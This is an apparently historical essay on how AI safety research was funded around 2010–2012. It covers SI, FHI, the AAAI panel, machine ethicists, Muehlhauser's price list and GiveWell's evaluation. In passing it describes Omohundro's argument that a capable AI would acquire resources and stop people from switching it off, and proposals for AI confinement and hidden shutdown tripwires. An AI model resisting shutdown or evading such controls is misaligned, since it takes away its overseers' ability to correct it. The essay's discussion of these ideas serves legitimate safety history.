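| Robin Hanson | Economist at George Mason University | Economic growth after machines can replace workers | Economic studies of AI |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist at the University of Louisville | Confining AI systems and designing their goals | Research students working on safety |

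Omohundro and Yampolskiy were the most promising of these researchers. *The Basic AI Drives*, which Omohundro presented at the 2008 AGI conference, argues that even a chess program, if capable enough, would have reasons to acquire money and computers and to stop people from switching it off. By 2012 he had a definite research plan, proposing to build AI in stages with a mathematical proof of safety at each. He also had no university duties to give up. Yampolskiy was already publishing on AI safety and had a university post, so he could supervise students.

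Legg was at least as worried as they were. In 2011 he told Alexander Kruel, a blogger who was interviewing researchers, that AI was his number one risk for the century. But Legg had just started a company with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and it had investors, so a grant large enough to hire a researcher would have meant little to him. People who took the danger seriously because they expected AGI fairly soon often had good reasons to be building it, and investors would pay them more than a charity could.

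Goertzel is a test case, because SI gave a grant for OpenCog and the money went into building AGI. He also wrote about safety. For example, his paper for the Oxford conference described an AGI design meant to keep benevolent goals as it improved itself. But a donor who wanted more of this work would have had to pay for specific safety papers.

Chalmers and Hanson had permanent jobs and many other interests. A grant would have paid for either of them to take a term or two away from teaching, or for a junior colleague. Chalmers is best known for work on consciousness, but his 2010 paper on the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence takes off, started a long debate in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Müller calls the paper a notable exception to academics' low opinion of anything with "singularity" in the title. Sandberg lists Hanson as a research associate of FHI,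 so FHI could already draw on some of his time. Hanson doubted that one AI project would suddenly overtake the rest of the world, so he would have studied AI's effects on the economy more readily than Friendly AI.

### Machine ethicists and their grants

Machine ethics had its own books and its own funders by 2010. In 2009, Wendell Wallach of Yale and Colin Allen of Indiana University had just published *Moral Machines* with Oxford University Press. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009), a post on their blog about artificial moral agents, followed the wider debate about AI's future. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, built programs that weighed a patient's welfare against the right to refuse treatment. At Georgia Tech the roboticist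 Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" to stop a military robot from firing when the laws of war forbade it.

Government agencies paid for a good part of this. The US Army funded Arkin's work on the governor, the National Science Foundation supported the Andersons, and the Office of Naval Research paid philosophers at California Polytechnic State University to write a long report on the ethics of military robots, published in 2008. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Georgetown and Yale to study how robots could tell right from wrong. At $1.5 million a year, this was more than SI and FHI together spent in 2010.

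Universities could evidently absorb large grants in machine ethics by 2014. They had laboratories, grant offices and students who needed projects. It is less clear that they could have used as much money in 2010, when the field was smaller. Those grants also paid for research on machines that people could switch off.

Machine ethics had some overlap with Friendly AI research. The Andersons' collection *Machine Ethics* (2011) included a chapter by J. Storrs Hall on ethics for self-improving machines, so they did not regard the topic as out of bounds. But Brundage, in a paper for the Oxford conference, examined the whole approach of giving an AI a machine ethics and found serious limits, some of them due to the nature of ethics itself. A donor could probably have paid for a few papers, a workshop or a critical review from machine ethicists. To get sustained work on catastrophic risk, the donor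 would have had to persuade them to leave a subject that agencies already funded well.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

Mainstream AI had by far the most technical talent. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz, his co-chair Bart Selman of Cornell University, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Tom Dietterich. None of the 25 worked for SI or FHI. After months of discussion by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering.

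One of the three subgroups considered long-term outcomes and loss of control. The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and drawing attention back to shorter-term problems. But its members also agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex computer systems would be valuable for avoiding surprises. Some wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and to work out how likely different versions were.

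The other subgroups said more about what research to fund. They recommended research on privacy, on transferring control between people and machines, and on systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. They also wanted research on the use of AI by criminals and hostile governments to begin before there was evidence of such use. Their discussion of law and ethics covered liability for an autonomous system's unforeseen mistakes and the effects of machines that appear to have feelings.

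Not all the panelists agreed with the summary. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on long-term concerns, later wrote in an email that an AI chain reaction within a few decades "should not be dismissed", and that he was trying his hardest to make it happen. Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried* reported that Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said the meeting had changed his thinking. He now mainly wanted to speak out, though, about the amount of personal data that companies collect.

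The panel's members had good jobs and plenty of respectable projects. The six who presented its work at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, in July 2009 came from Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, the University of Massachusetts, the University of Southern California and Columbia. A donor could not have hired them away to a small nonprofit in California, but could have paid for one or two of their students. Horvitz seems to have thought the subject needed steadier support than one meeting. In a memo published by Microsoft (2016), he recalls wanting a long-term program of study, which eventually became a project at Stanford University.

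In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, Selman recalls that the panelists in 2009 wanted careful study but saw no urgency, and that warnings came from outside AI and struck them as alarmist. Five years later many researchers had changed their minds. Selman says the main reason was that computers had begun to see and hear, thanks largely to neural networks. If this is right, technical progress persuaded AI researchers, and donors could not have bought that progress in 2010.

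### Whether money would have changed what they worked on

One view is that these academics could have worked on AI risk if they had been funded. They had the skills, some had said in public that the subject deserved study, and dozens wrote papers for FHI's conference without pay, but they lacked a grant with "AI risk" in its title that a department would respect. FHI's work on human enhancement gives this view some support. Philosophers who cared about extinction were able to switch to enhancement for a grant, so AI researchers could presumably have switched to extinction in the same way.

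But FHI's researchers also kept what time they could for the questions they preferred, and an AI researcher who thought an intelligence explosion very unlikely would have had the same incentive to do so. A specialist in software verification could have described an existing project as research on controlling advanced AI and continued it unchanged. The donor would have struggled to detect this, because the AAAI panel recommended better methods for verifying complex systems, and that description fits both the existing project and new research on controlling advanced AI.

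Relabeled work may still have value, since extra money for verification pays for more of it. But the methods of 2010 dealt mainly with programs whose rules people could read, and the AI systems that later caused alarm were neural networks, whose rules nobody had written. So much of the technical work that was easiest to fund would have been about the wrong kind of system, though a donor at the time could hardly have known this.

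Kruel's interviews are the best direct evidence of what AI researchers thought. From 2011 he wrote to academics and engineers to ask how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction and how important it was to study the risk beforehand. *Interview series on risks from AI* reproduces his questions. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees and concludes that most found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, put the probability at zero and called the idea ludicrous, and Brandon Rohrer put it at less than 1 percent. Michael Dyer thought it certain that machines would end human dominance. Kruel wrote on behalf of a blog, and the people who answered were not a random sample, so the exact balance of their opinions is weak evidence of what the field thought.

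A researcher who gives extinction a 1 percent chance could consistently think that a few people should work on preventing it. Müller makes this argument with a figure of 3 percent. But few people give up a promising line of work for a danger they consider that remote. SI seems to have seen the leading AGI researchers as people it still had to convince. Its 2012 plan, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, proposes conversations and introductory papers aimed at Legg, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum and the neuroscientist Henry Markram. One reader objected that SI would do harm if it approached such experts while it still looked like a group of cranks.

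There was a small reserve of researchers outside the two institutes. Nine people had already published on the risk or did so soon after, and could plausibly have taken a grant to do more: Omohundro, Yampolskiy, Hutter, Chalmers, Hanson, Brundage, Kornai, Potapov and Rodionov. If each had given a quarter to half of their time, they would have added the equivalent of about 2 to 4.5 full-time researchers to the four to eight at SI and FHI. This estimate is partly a guess about their willingness, and a grant competition in 2015 tested a larger pool. It also assumes that a donor in 2010 could have found people such as Brundage and Kornai two years before they answered FHI's call.

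Students would have been easier to recruit into AI safety than professors, because they had not yet chosen a specialty. Hutter, Yampolskiy and Chalmers could all supervise doctoral work. If each had taken two students, an ordinary university grant could have covered all six. The students would have finished around 2015 if their supervisors could find them problems well defined enough for a thesis.

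## What the organizations said more money would buy

### SI's answer to GiveWell in February 2011

In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky asked SI whether substantially more funding would lead it to expand. Murray and the others replied that they had no immediate plans for more funding, but mentioned some possible uses. Vassar's proposed panel of experts on subjects such as diet, called the Persistent Problems Group, needed money, though it might not be part of SI. SI was also considering better living and working space. Its needs could grow a lot later, since a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once SI had laid the theoretical groundwork and found the right team.

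Only the last of these was about AI, and SI was not ready to start it. The Persistent Problems Group was the only research project that could have used money immediately. Murray added in a note that the group would do experiments as well as review the literature, and would employ promising young scientists full-time, free from teaching and grant applications. A large unrestricted grant to SI that spring might therefore have partly funded research on nutrition.

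Louie Helm of SI later wrote on LessWrong that it was a lie to call the conversation with Murray an interview with SI, because Murray was a visitor who ran a student program and knew nothing about SI's funding needs. Helm also said that Karnofsky had picked Murray because both came from New York, and that nobody who understood SI's finances had seen the notes before GiveWell published them.

Karnofsky replied that he had emailed Vassar to ask whom he should meet, and Vassar had sent him to Murray. Justin Shovelain and an SI donor also attended the meeting. Murray had then asked him to show the notes to Willey and Vassar, and both had sent corrections. Helm admitted having known none of this. The notes include Willey's emailed comment on the 2009 receipts, which supports part of Karnofsky's account.

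SI's president and its chief operating officer therefore both had a chance to change the answer about funding, but neither did. They may have been checking only for factual mistakes, and Murray could hardly have known what Yudkowsky would do with a million dollars. The interview is good evidence that SI had no expansion plan ready in early 2011, but weaker evidence that its leaders could not have thought of one. Karnofsky offered a second conversation about funding if SI wanted it.

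SI may also have had no plan because it had nobody to write one. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a June 2012 post by Luke Muehlhauser, lists what SI had gained in the previous nine months: a strategic plan, a donor database, a team of remote contractors and an office where the staff worked together. Muehlhauser had joined SI as an intern in April 2011 and was running it by then. He writes that SI, like many nonprofits with less than $1 million a year, had found it hard to attract good executives. If SI had no strategic plan in February 2011, "no immediate plans for more funding" is weak evidence of what money could have bought.

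### Muehlhauser's price list

Muehlhauser gave a much fuller answer in late May and early June 2012, in a series of LessWrong posts called "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction". Each post described something that donations to SI could pay for. The table gives his costs. The third column lists staff hours where he estimated them but did not price them.

| Project | Stated cost | People needed | Later outcome |
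|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly wiki on AI risk | $462,000 over two years | SI researchers as editors, plus part-time remote writers | SI improved LessWrong's existing wiki by November 2012 |
| Commissioned papers | $20,000 for the one example | Established academics | The example apparently never appeared |
| Short primers | $5,000 each, plus $2,000 per translation | A good writer for 80 hours each | Unclear |
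| *Open Problems in Friendly AI* | $40,000 | Yudkowsky for two months, Muehlhauser for 150 or 250 hours, other researchers | Not finished by October 2013 |
| Survey of responses to AI risk | $5,500 | Kaj Sotala, and Muehlhauser for 30 hours | A journal later published it |
| AGI-Impacts conference series | No cost given | Organizers and contributors | First meeting in December 2012 |
| SPARC, a summer program for gifted high school students | About $30,000 | Instructors | Set for August 2012 |
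| Other recruiting of young mathematicians | No cost given | Mathematicians willing to talk to students | Unclear |
| Outreach to AGI researchers | No cost given | People whom those researchers would take seriously | Unclear |
| Strategy research, such as a study of scientists who gave up dangerous work | No cost given | SI researchers | Under way in June 2012 |
| Friendly AI team | No cost given | Exceptional mathematicians committed to reducing AI risk | Research workshop in November 2012 |

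The wiki accounts for most of the money. In *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, Muehlhauser proposes open-access articles that only selected authors could write or edit, pitched at about the level of *Scientific American*. He budgets $384,000 for remote researchers and writers, $48,000 for SI staff time and $30,000 for design and hosting. He names about 110 example articles, so each would have cost roughly $4,200.

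Muehlhauser gives the staff time as 1,920 hours, or 80 hours a week for 24 months, but 80 hours a week for two years is more than 8,000 hours. He probably meant 80 hours a month, which comes to 1,920. If he meant 80 a week, then at the same rate of $25 an hour, staff time would cost about $208,000 and the whole wiki about $622,000.

Muehlhauser argued for the wiki on the grounds that most research on AI risk had never been written up, and existed only in the heads and private documents of people such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman and Armstrong. If so, paying people to write down what others already knew could have produced useful work without any new discoveries. SI had not done this before, he wrote, because authors as skilled and productive as Bostrom were extremely rare, and almost none of them cared about AI risk. The wiki was a way around that shortage, because SI already had more than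 a dozen part-time remote researchers who were fairly cheap.

Readers of the post were divided. Sotala, one of SI's remote researchers, objected that almost any use of money can be made to sound attractive, and that a budget has to show which use is best. Another reader had noticed that Muehlhauser's own writing tended to explain the basics at length and stop before reaching new ideas, and feared that SI would do the same on a larger scale. This reader suggested improving the LessWrong wiki instead, which SI did within months. The cheaper version may have given SI much of what it wanted, in which case the job was worth less than the $462,000.

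The primers were to be ten-page introductions to existential risk, AI risk, Friendly AI, optimal philanthropy and rationality. All five would have cost $25,000, which SI could easily have afforded. Muehlhauser wrote that the main difficulty was finding good writers who knew the material. He could think of three (himself, Yudkowsky and the blogger who wrote as Yvain), and all were busy. More money would have helped only if it had freed one of them from other work.

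In *Building the AI risk research community*, Muehlhauser estimates that there were about four researchers at SI and four at FHI. But the three people he names at SI add up to only 1.55 full-time posts: about 40 percent of Shulman's time, 25 percent of Muehlhauser's own and 90 percent of Sotala's. He also counts part of the time of other remote researchers. Yudkowsky was not doing any AI research at the time because he was helping to launch the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches people to reason better. At FHI, Bostrom and Armstrong were working almost full-time on AI risk, but Muehlhauser was unsure about Sandberg and Müller.

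SI spent about twice as much in 2012 as in 2010, but 1.55 posts is about half the low estimate of three for SI in early 2011, which included the visiting fellows. Counting the other remote researchers would narrow the gap, and the two counts use different methods. Still, the comparison gives no sign that doubling SI's budget doubled its research on AI risk.

The survey was the cheapest item, and SI was already working on it. It would classify proposals for dealing with AI risk, from regulation to confining AI systems, and most of its $5,500 cost was for Sotala's time. Muehlhauser also wanted a conference that would build on AGI-Impacts, which FHI held that December. According to MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Shulman spoke there on whether untrustworthy emulations of human brains could help make trustworthy ones. The meeting also had a prize for technical progress on AI safety,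 an idea Muehlhauser had mentioned in May.

The same newsletter announced a paper by Armstrong and Sotala on how well people had predicted AI. The paper now carries a notice that an error in the dataset undermines its findings. SI and FHI could evidently write and publish papers, but a count of papers would overstate the value of the work.

### Recruiting mathematicians

Muehlhauser expected Friendly AI to require new mathematics, so SI looked for young people with exceptional mathematical talent. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, he called Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* one of SI's best recruiting tools. He wanted to print its first chapters cheaply in Taiwan and give them out in leading mathematics departments. He also considered sponsoring programming and mathematics competitions, and arranging a series of conversations so that an interested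 student would always have someone else to talk to. SPARC was the only one of these plans with a price.

SPARC was also the clearest example in the series of a project that needed money to expand. Muehlhauser told a reader that a version for undergraduates was "in planning, if we can raise the funding". The organizers had filled the high school program by writing directly to the students they wanted, so they could find suitable people. But SPARC taught rationality and had no classes on catastrophic risk. A student who attended at 17 might have started research on Friendly AI five or ten years later, if at all.

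SI was slower with people who came to it. A 20-year-old mathematics student commented on the post that they already accepted the case for reducing AI risk and wanted to be a researcher, and asked how to find out whether they would be any good. Muehlhauser told them to email Helm and linked to some suggestions. Another reader said they had offered to volunteer several times and never got a reply. Muehlhauser answered that SI had six to eight productive volunteers, and that far fewer than a fifth of those who offered turned out to be useful. He may well have been right about most of them, but SI had few staff who could spend months finding the exceptions, so a paid supervisor might have done more for recruiting than another thousand copies of a book.

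The Friendly AI team needed people with much rarer qualifications. Muehlhauser wanted mathematicians who could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, and who were also trustworthy and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. He wrote in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* that the number of people on Earth who qualified "may be very close to 0". SI would therefore find people with enough mathematical ability, train them in AI risk and rationality, concentrate on those who became committed, and try out the best for three months before choosing the team.

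SI had hardly tested whether people were as scarce as this suggests. One reader of the post, who had won a gold medal at the Olympiad, wrote that in the 20 years since, nobody had contacted them about a project that needed mathematical talent. By then they had not used their mathematics much since university and doubted that they would still be a good choice. At little cost, a donor could have paid someone to write to every recent medalist and find out whether the number really was close to zero.

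Secrecy made the shortage worse. Muehlhauser thought that much of SI's technical research agenda should stay secret, like the DNA of an artificial supervirus, because knowledge of how to build AGI could help people who cared less about safety. In the 2011 interview, SI also told Karnofsky that publishing generally useful knowledge about AGI could be dangerous and work against its mission. He answered that SI could still prove its competence with commercial products in harmless areas such as speech recognition, but SI broadly disagreed. An institute that has to trust every researcher with dangerous secrets can hire far fewer people than one that publishes its problems and pays whoever solves them. One reader suggested that SI publish limited mathematical problems and offer grants for them.

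As a step in this direction, *Open Problems in Friendly AI* would state as precisely as possible the problems that SI considered safe to publish, so that outside researchers could work on them. Muehlhauser had proposed the document when he arrived in 2011. He wrote that many smart people who became worried about AI immediately asked what the technical research agenda was, and that SI had not yet explained much of it. He wanted Yudkowsky to spend a month writing posts about the problems. A larger team would then turn the posts into an academic document over several months, and the $40,000 would pay that team.

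The project depended on Yudkowsky, who was busy with CFAR. In October 2013 he still had to write up the open problems, according to conversation notes from Open Philanthropy (2013), now called Coefficient Giving. The delay also held up other spending. Muehlhauser had planned to send the write-up to mathematicians who did not care about AI risk but might enjoy the problems, and a donor who wanted to fund doctoral theses on Friendly AI would have needed something like it.

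### The grant to Rachael Briggs

Commissioned papers could have been expanded more easily than anything else on the list, because their authors would already have jobs and training. SI had just granted the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 for an introductory paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of how a rational agent should choose when others can predict its decisions.

The usual example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, which ranks choices only by their effects, recommends taking both boxes because the choice cannot change what is already inside. Timeless decision theory recommends taking only the second box because the prediction and the choice both depend on the same reasoning,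 so people who reason this way usually get the $1 million.

In *Funding good research*, Muehlhauser explains how the grant worked. SI thought of a paper it wanted but could not write itself, then approached Briggs, an academic who seemed well suited to the job. Briggs was a good explainer, and *The Philosopher's Annual* had twice listed one of Briggs's decision theory papers among the year's ten best philosophy papers. In return for the money, Briggs was to get the paper into one of ten journals SI had named in advance, such as *Noûs* or *Erkenntnis*. SI would comment on the outline and the drafts.

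This was a sensible way to pay outsiders. Briggs did not have to leave a university post or join an unfashionable institute. The required topic made it hard to relabel existing work, and the journals' referees would check the quality. Muehlhauser named three more possible papers and the kind of person who might write each: Martin Peterson on moral uncertainty, Omohundro on whether advanced AIs would behave like the rational agents of economics, and Thomas Nielsen on how machines could learn preferences from human behavior. He said these were only examples, not necessarily good investments. At $20,000 each, the three papers would have cost $60,000.

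Some readers thought $20,000 was a lot for one paper. The reply was that it would take many months even for someone as skilled as Briggs, who had to fit about 200 pages of material into the 20 or 30 that a journal would print. At that length, SI was paying $670 to $1,000 a page, a third to a half of what the US Department of Defense had paid for a paper that another reader had just written. That paper cost $2,000 a page, of which the reader received about a quarter. Another reader thought the price was worth it if SI wanted philosophers' respect, because a paper by Briggs would get more attention than dozens by other people.

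Briggs's paper seems never to have appeared. In April 2013 MIRI recommended a different paper, written by Alex Altair while he was a research fellow there, as a handy introduction to the theory for philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians. Altair's paper describes cases in which causal decision theory and its main rival, evidential decision theory, both fail systematically. MIRI would hardly have needed it as an introduction if Briggs had published one in a leading journal. It is unclear whether Briggs gave up, the journals rejected the paper or SI changed its mind, and how much of the money SI paid.

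SI had had similar trouble before, which makes the failed grant more significant. It had raised money for a set of specific papers, and a commenter on the 2011 LessWrong post *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar* reported what happened to them. The commenter was evidently Shulman, since he mentions a paper "by myself and Anders Sandberg".

| Planned paper | Position in 2011 |
|---|---|
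| Containing a superintelligence | Accepted by a conference that was then cancelled, and looking for another venue |
| Brain emulation and AGI | Late, but submitted to a journal |
| Collective action problems and AI risk | Submitted to an essay collection |
| Philanthropy and AI risk | The first author never delivered, and a second had not finished |
| Answers to common questions about the singularity | A version existed |

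Shulman thought SI had badly underestimated how hard it was to find skilled people, through the Visiting Fellows program or otherwise. SI had also failed to set up the system it had planned for reporting progress to donors. The money eventually led to four of the five papers, in some form. But a donor who had expected them within a year would have been disappointed, and might reasonably have refused to pay for ten more. A lack of people to manage authors was part of what kept SI from spending more on papers.

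### What FHI could do with $200,000

In the same discussion, Shulman said that FHI put the cost of a two-year postdoc at about $200,000, including travel, conferences, journal fees and a share of administration. Shulman worked at SI, which competed with FHI for donors, so he had no obvious reason to flatter FHI. Later figures are consistent with the estimate. In April 2014 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, answering questions for Open Philanthropy (2014), said that FHI spent about £700,000 a year on 12 staff, nine of them researchers. He put the cost of another year of a researcher's time at £55,000 to £77,000, or roughly $92,000 to $129,000.

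Shulman believed that FHI would hire more people if it had more money. But he warned donors not to expect another Bostrom. Academics are reluctant to work on someone else's research agenda, and some of FHI's recruits had done essentially nothing on existential risk. He guessed that one in every two or three hires was as useful as Sandberg or the philosopher Toby Ord, which put the real cost of a year of such a person's work at $200,000 to $300,000. That cost would fall over time if, as Shulman thought, good researchers were more likely to stay. A donor could also have paid for a post devoted to machine intelligence, which would have made it easier to see what the money had produced.

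Another reader pointed out that only Bostrom and Sandberg, and perhaps Hanson, seemed to be working on AI risk at FHI, and concluded that well under half of any extra money would go to the subject. Someone at FHI replied with the complaint about chasing academic grants that Sandberg later quoted. This was probably Bostrom, because the writer discussed whom to recruit and what "I'd prefer to do with unrestricted funds". The writer added that FHI had no guarantee of future funding, and that it would be unfortunate if its less relevant work put private donors off giving.

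This complaint has some merit. Refusing to fund FHI because it worked on other subjects would have been a mistake if it did so only because nobody would fund AI risk. When the reader asked what share of a new unrestricted donation would pay for highly relevant research, the FHI writer replied "a high fraction", as one would expect from a fundraiser. The rest of the answer is more useful because it describes a choice FHI would have faced even with more money, between hiring a weaker researcher with a long record in the field and a slightly stronger one who might turn to irrelevant work.

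Still, FHI's request was much easier to act on than most of SI's. The job had a known cost, an employer with a payroll, and duties an academic could understand. A donor with $200,000 could have funded one more postdoc in Oxford without waiting for a research agenda or a team of Olympiad medalists.

### Adding up the requests

The items that Muehlhauser priced come to $582,500, counting one commissioned paper and five primers without translations:

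| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Scholarly wiki | $462,000 |
| Open problems | $40,000 |
| SPARC | $30,000 |
| Five primers | $25,000 |
| Briggs grant | $20,000 |
| Survey | $5,500 |
| Total | $582,500 |

The whole list would have cost about 44 percent of what SI spent in 2012. But the wiki would have taken two years, so the first year would have cost $351,500, or 27 percent of SI's spending. The second year's costs would have been only the rest of the wiki and perhaps another SPARC. Without the wiki, the list costs $120,500. SI had more than three times that in the bank at the start of 2012, although it had good reasons to keep a reserve.

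A grant of $1 million a year would have been nearly three times the first year's cost. Spending the rest on postdocs at FHI's price would have meant funding six or seven, at an institute that then had only a handful of researchers. If Shulman's guess about recruits was right, two or three of the postdocs would have become as useful as Sandberg or Ord.

The sum leaves out the projects without a price, and the Friendly AI team alone might have cost more than everything else combined. It also leaves out most of the staff's own time, which was scarcer than money. The primers, the open problems and the survey would have taken Muehlhauser 580 to 680 hours if he had written all five primers himself. He also ran the institute, and was spending a quarter of his time on AI risk research, or about 500 hours in a normal working year.

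A few people near SI thought on a larger scale. *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar*, which came out of an evening's discussion at a rationality camp, suggested that 100 good papers in the right journals would persuade many AI researchers to take safety seriously. At $100,000 each, the cost of a graduate student for a year, the papers would have cost $10 million. SI did not endorse the calculation. One reader asked what the eleventh paper could say after ten had warned that AGI was dangerous. Another proposed narrower subjects, such as whether particular designs for an AI's goals would stay stable, or how to give an AI a fake network connection as a safety measure. These were real research topics, but somebody would have had to define them and find a hundred people to work on them.

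SI and FHI were both asking for money, so they had reason to exaggerate how well they could use it. Their statements about what money could not fix were likely to put donors off, which makes those statements more believable. Muehlhauser had nothing to gain by writing that the only suitable authors for his primers were busy, or that perhaps nobody on Earth was qualified for his Friendly AI team. The 2011 reply to Karnofsky also went against SI's interest, since GiveWell could have sent it many new donors.

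SI told GiveWell that it had no immediate plans, but within about 16 months, once it had a manager with time to plan, it produced a list of projects. This supports the view that SI had been short of managers more than of ideas. But most of the listed projects then shrank, stalled or came late, even though donations to SI passed $1 million that year. Some may never have been funded, but a lack of funding cannot explain what happened to the open problems, which were waiting for Yudkowsky, or to the Briggs paper, for which SI had already awarded the money.

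## GiveWell's evaluation and the replies

Holden Karnofsky looked into SI on and off for nearly two years before he explained, in May 2012, why GiveWell would not recommend it. He disagreed with SI's theory of AI and doubted that SI was competent to carry out its plans. Muehlhauser, SI's new director, accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism of its management. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky then disagreed in public about how much a lack of money had been the problem.

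### From the first doubts to GiveWell Labs

Karnofsky first wrote about SI in *Singularity Summit*, a short GiveWell blog post from June 2010. At the time, he knew the subject only from a conversation with Vassar and from reading LessWrong and Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He thought AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but he did not think SI gave donors a strong opportunity to do good.

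In the comments that August, a reader asked how any charity that helps people alive today could match one that made extinction even slightly less likely. Karnofsky agreed with the literal point, and wrote that cutting the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 percent would be worth a lot of money. But he had discussed many projects that were supposed to do something like this, and none had convinced him. It bothered him that the arguments would have sounded just as good for any project, whoever worked on it. He had more trust in projects that were expected to produce a tangible result in the short or medium term, because the people running them would find out sooner if they were wrong.

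Nick Beckstead, who later helped to review Karnofsky's 2012 post, replied that voting can be reasonable even though a voter in some American swing states has only about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election. Karnofsky answered that he did not object to small probabilities. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers, but he had no estimate of SI's chance of success, however small, that he trusted. A donor without such an estimate cannot judge the value of SI's work at any budget, and so cannot say how much money SI could use well.

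SI had no immediate plans for more funding in the February 2011 interview, and Karnofsky was still unsure afterward whether to tell its existing donors to keep giving ("hold") or to stop ("sell"). That May, he spoke by phone with one of them, Jaan Tallinn, about what SI had produced and what it might do next (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn believed strongly in SI's mission and put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, but he said SI seemed to have enough funding for its current work. If it had more, he thought it should expand its search for technical answers, such as "tripwires" that an AGI would not notice and that would shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky doubted that SI's team could build such tools at that time.

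Tallinn's remark is good evidence that SI's existing work had no funding gap in spring 2011, because he had good reason to say the opposite. It is weaker evidence about a larger research program, which he wanted but SI had not yet planned.

GiveWell was soon able to fund such a program. Until 2011 it had to recommend charities without knowing how much money would follow, so it looked for ones that could use almost any amount. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) described a new project that would drop this requirement and consider any opportunity in any field. It would take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time, and donors had already committed at least $1 million to it, slightly more than SI spent in all of 2011. GiveWell Labs could also fund a single project, so SI did not need to show that it could use unlimited funds.

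SI seems to have made little of this opportunity. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote in the comments on GiveWell's old post that SI had first implied that it had no room for more funding and had since implied that it did, but had shown no interest in explaining this to him. Muehlhauser had been executive director for only about two months. He began publishing his price list in late May, after Karnofsky had given his verdict. For eight months, an evaluator with $1 million to place had been willing to hear what SI would do with more money. A shortage of managers explains SI's failure to give him a list better than a shortage of interested funders does.

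### The verdict on SI's theory

Karnofsky published the 2012 post only on LessWrong, where he expected to find everyone who would care about it. GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend SI, but Karnofsky warned readers not to attribute his specific arguments to his colleagues. He had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on rationality, and a large part of SI's other public writing. He had also talked at length with SI's supporters and with people outside SI who he thought understood the issues. He used no private information in the post.

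GiveWell had never run a trial, such as a small grant for one project, followed a year later by a check on how SI had used it. Karnofsky could therefore judge SI's arguments and its record, but had no direct evidence of what SI would do with an extra $100,000. He also limited how much more time he would spend on the question, promising to read up to 50,000 words of replies if SI's director or a majority of its board had approved them.

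Karnofsky had three objections to SI's theory. First, he thought an AGI designed to be Friendly would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof of its safety, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. Second, he thought SI ignored the difference between agents and tools. An agent works out the best action and takes it, whereas a tool only shows the result to its user, as Google Maps does with a route. Karnofsky expected that AGI could be a tool and that this would be much safer. Third, he thought specialized AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He put the chance that SI's idea of Friendliness would end up irrelevant or meaningless above 90 percent. He concluded that SI's work would probably have no effect, but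 that any effect it did have would make extinction more likely.

If Karnofsky was right, good management would not have helped, because more Friendly AI theory would have been useless or harmful. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had raised a similar doubt during the 2011 call between Karnofsky and Tallinn. He thought SI's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to whatever happened. Karnofsky compared the situation to finding a bomb that nobody present understands. He said that people who know so little about bombs will not help the bomb squad by thinking up suggestions before it arrives, and should work on something else.

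Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky replied that even the builders of a tool would need people who could read a mathematical design for an AI and foresee how it would affect what humans value. SI wanted to employ such people, who would not be committed to one design. Part of their job would be to work out which approaches were safest and which kinds of research were likely to stay relevant.

This was a reasonable answer to the charge that SI was betting on one theory, but it broadened SI's mission and made its progress harder to check. Karnofsky responded that donors can see whether an organization with a narrow task delivers the definite results it promises, but they have to rely much more on the quality of the staff if the organization will do whatever reduces the risk from AI. So even a donor who accepted SI's answer about the theory had to decide whether SI was a good organization.

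### SI as an organization

Muehlhauser read a draft of the post and generally agreed with it. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong but never answered by SI in clear writing. The head of a charity rarely supports its critic this strongly. However, Muehlhauser had taken over only six months earlier, and criticism of SI's record before he arrived made his own reforms look better. His concessions are most convincing where he named something specific that SI had not done.

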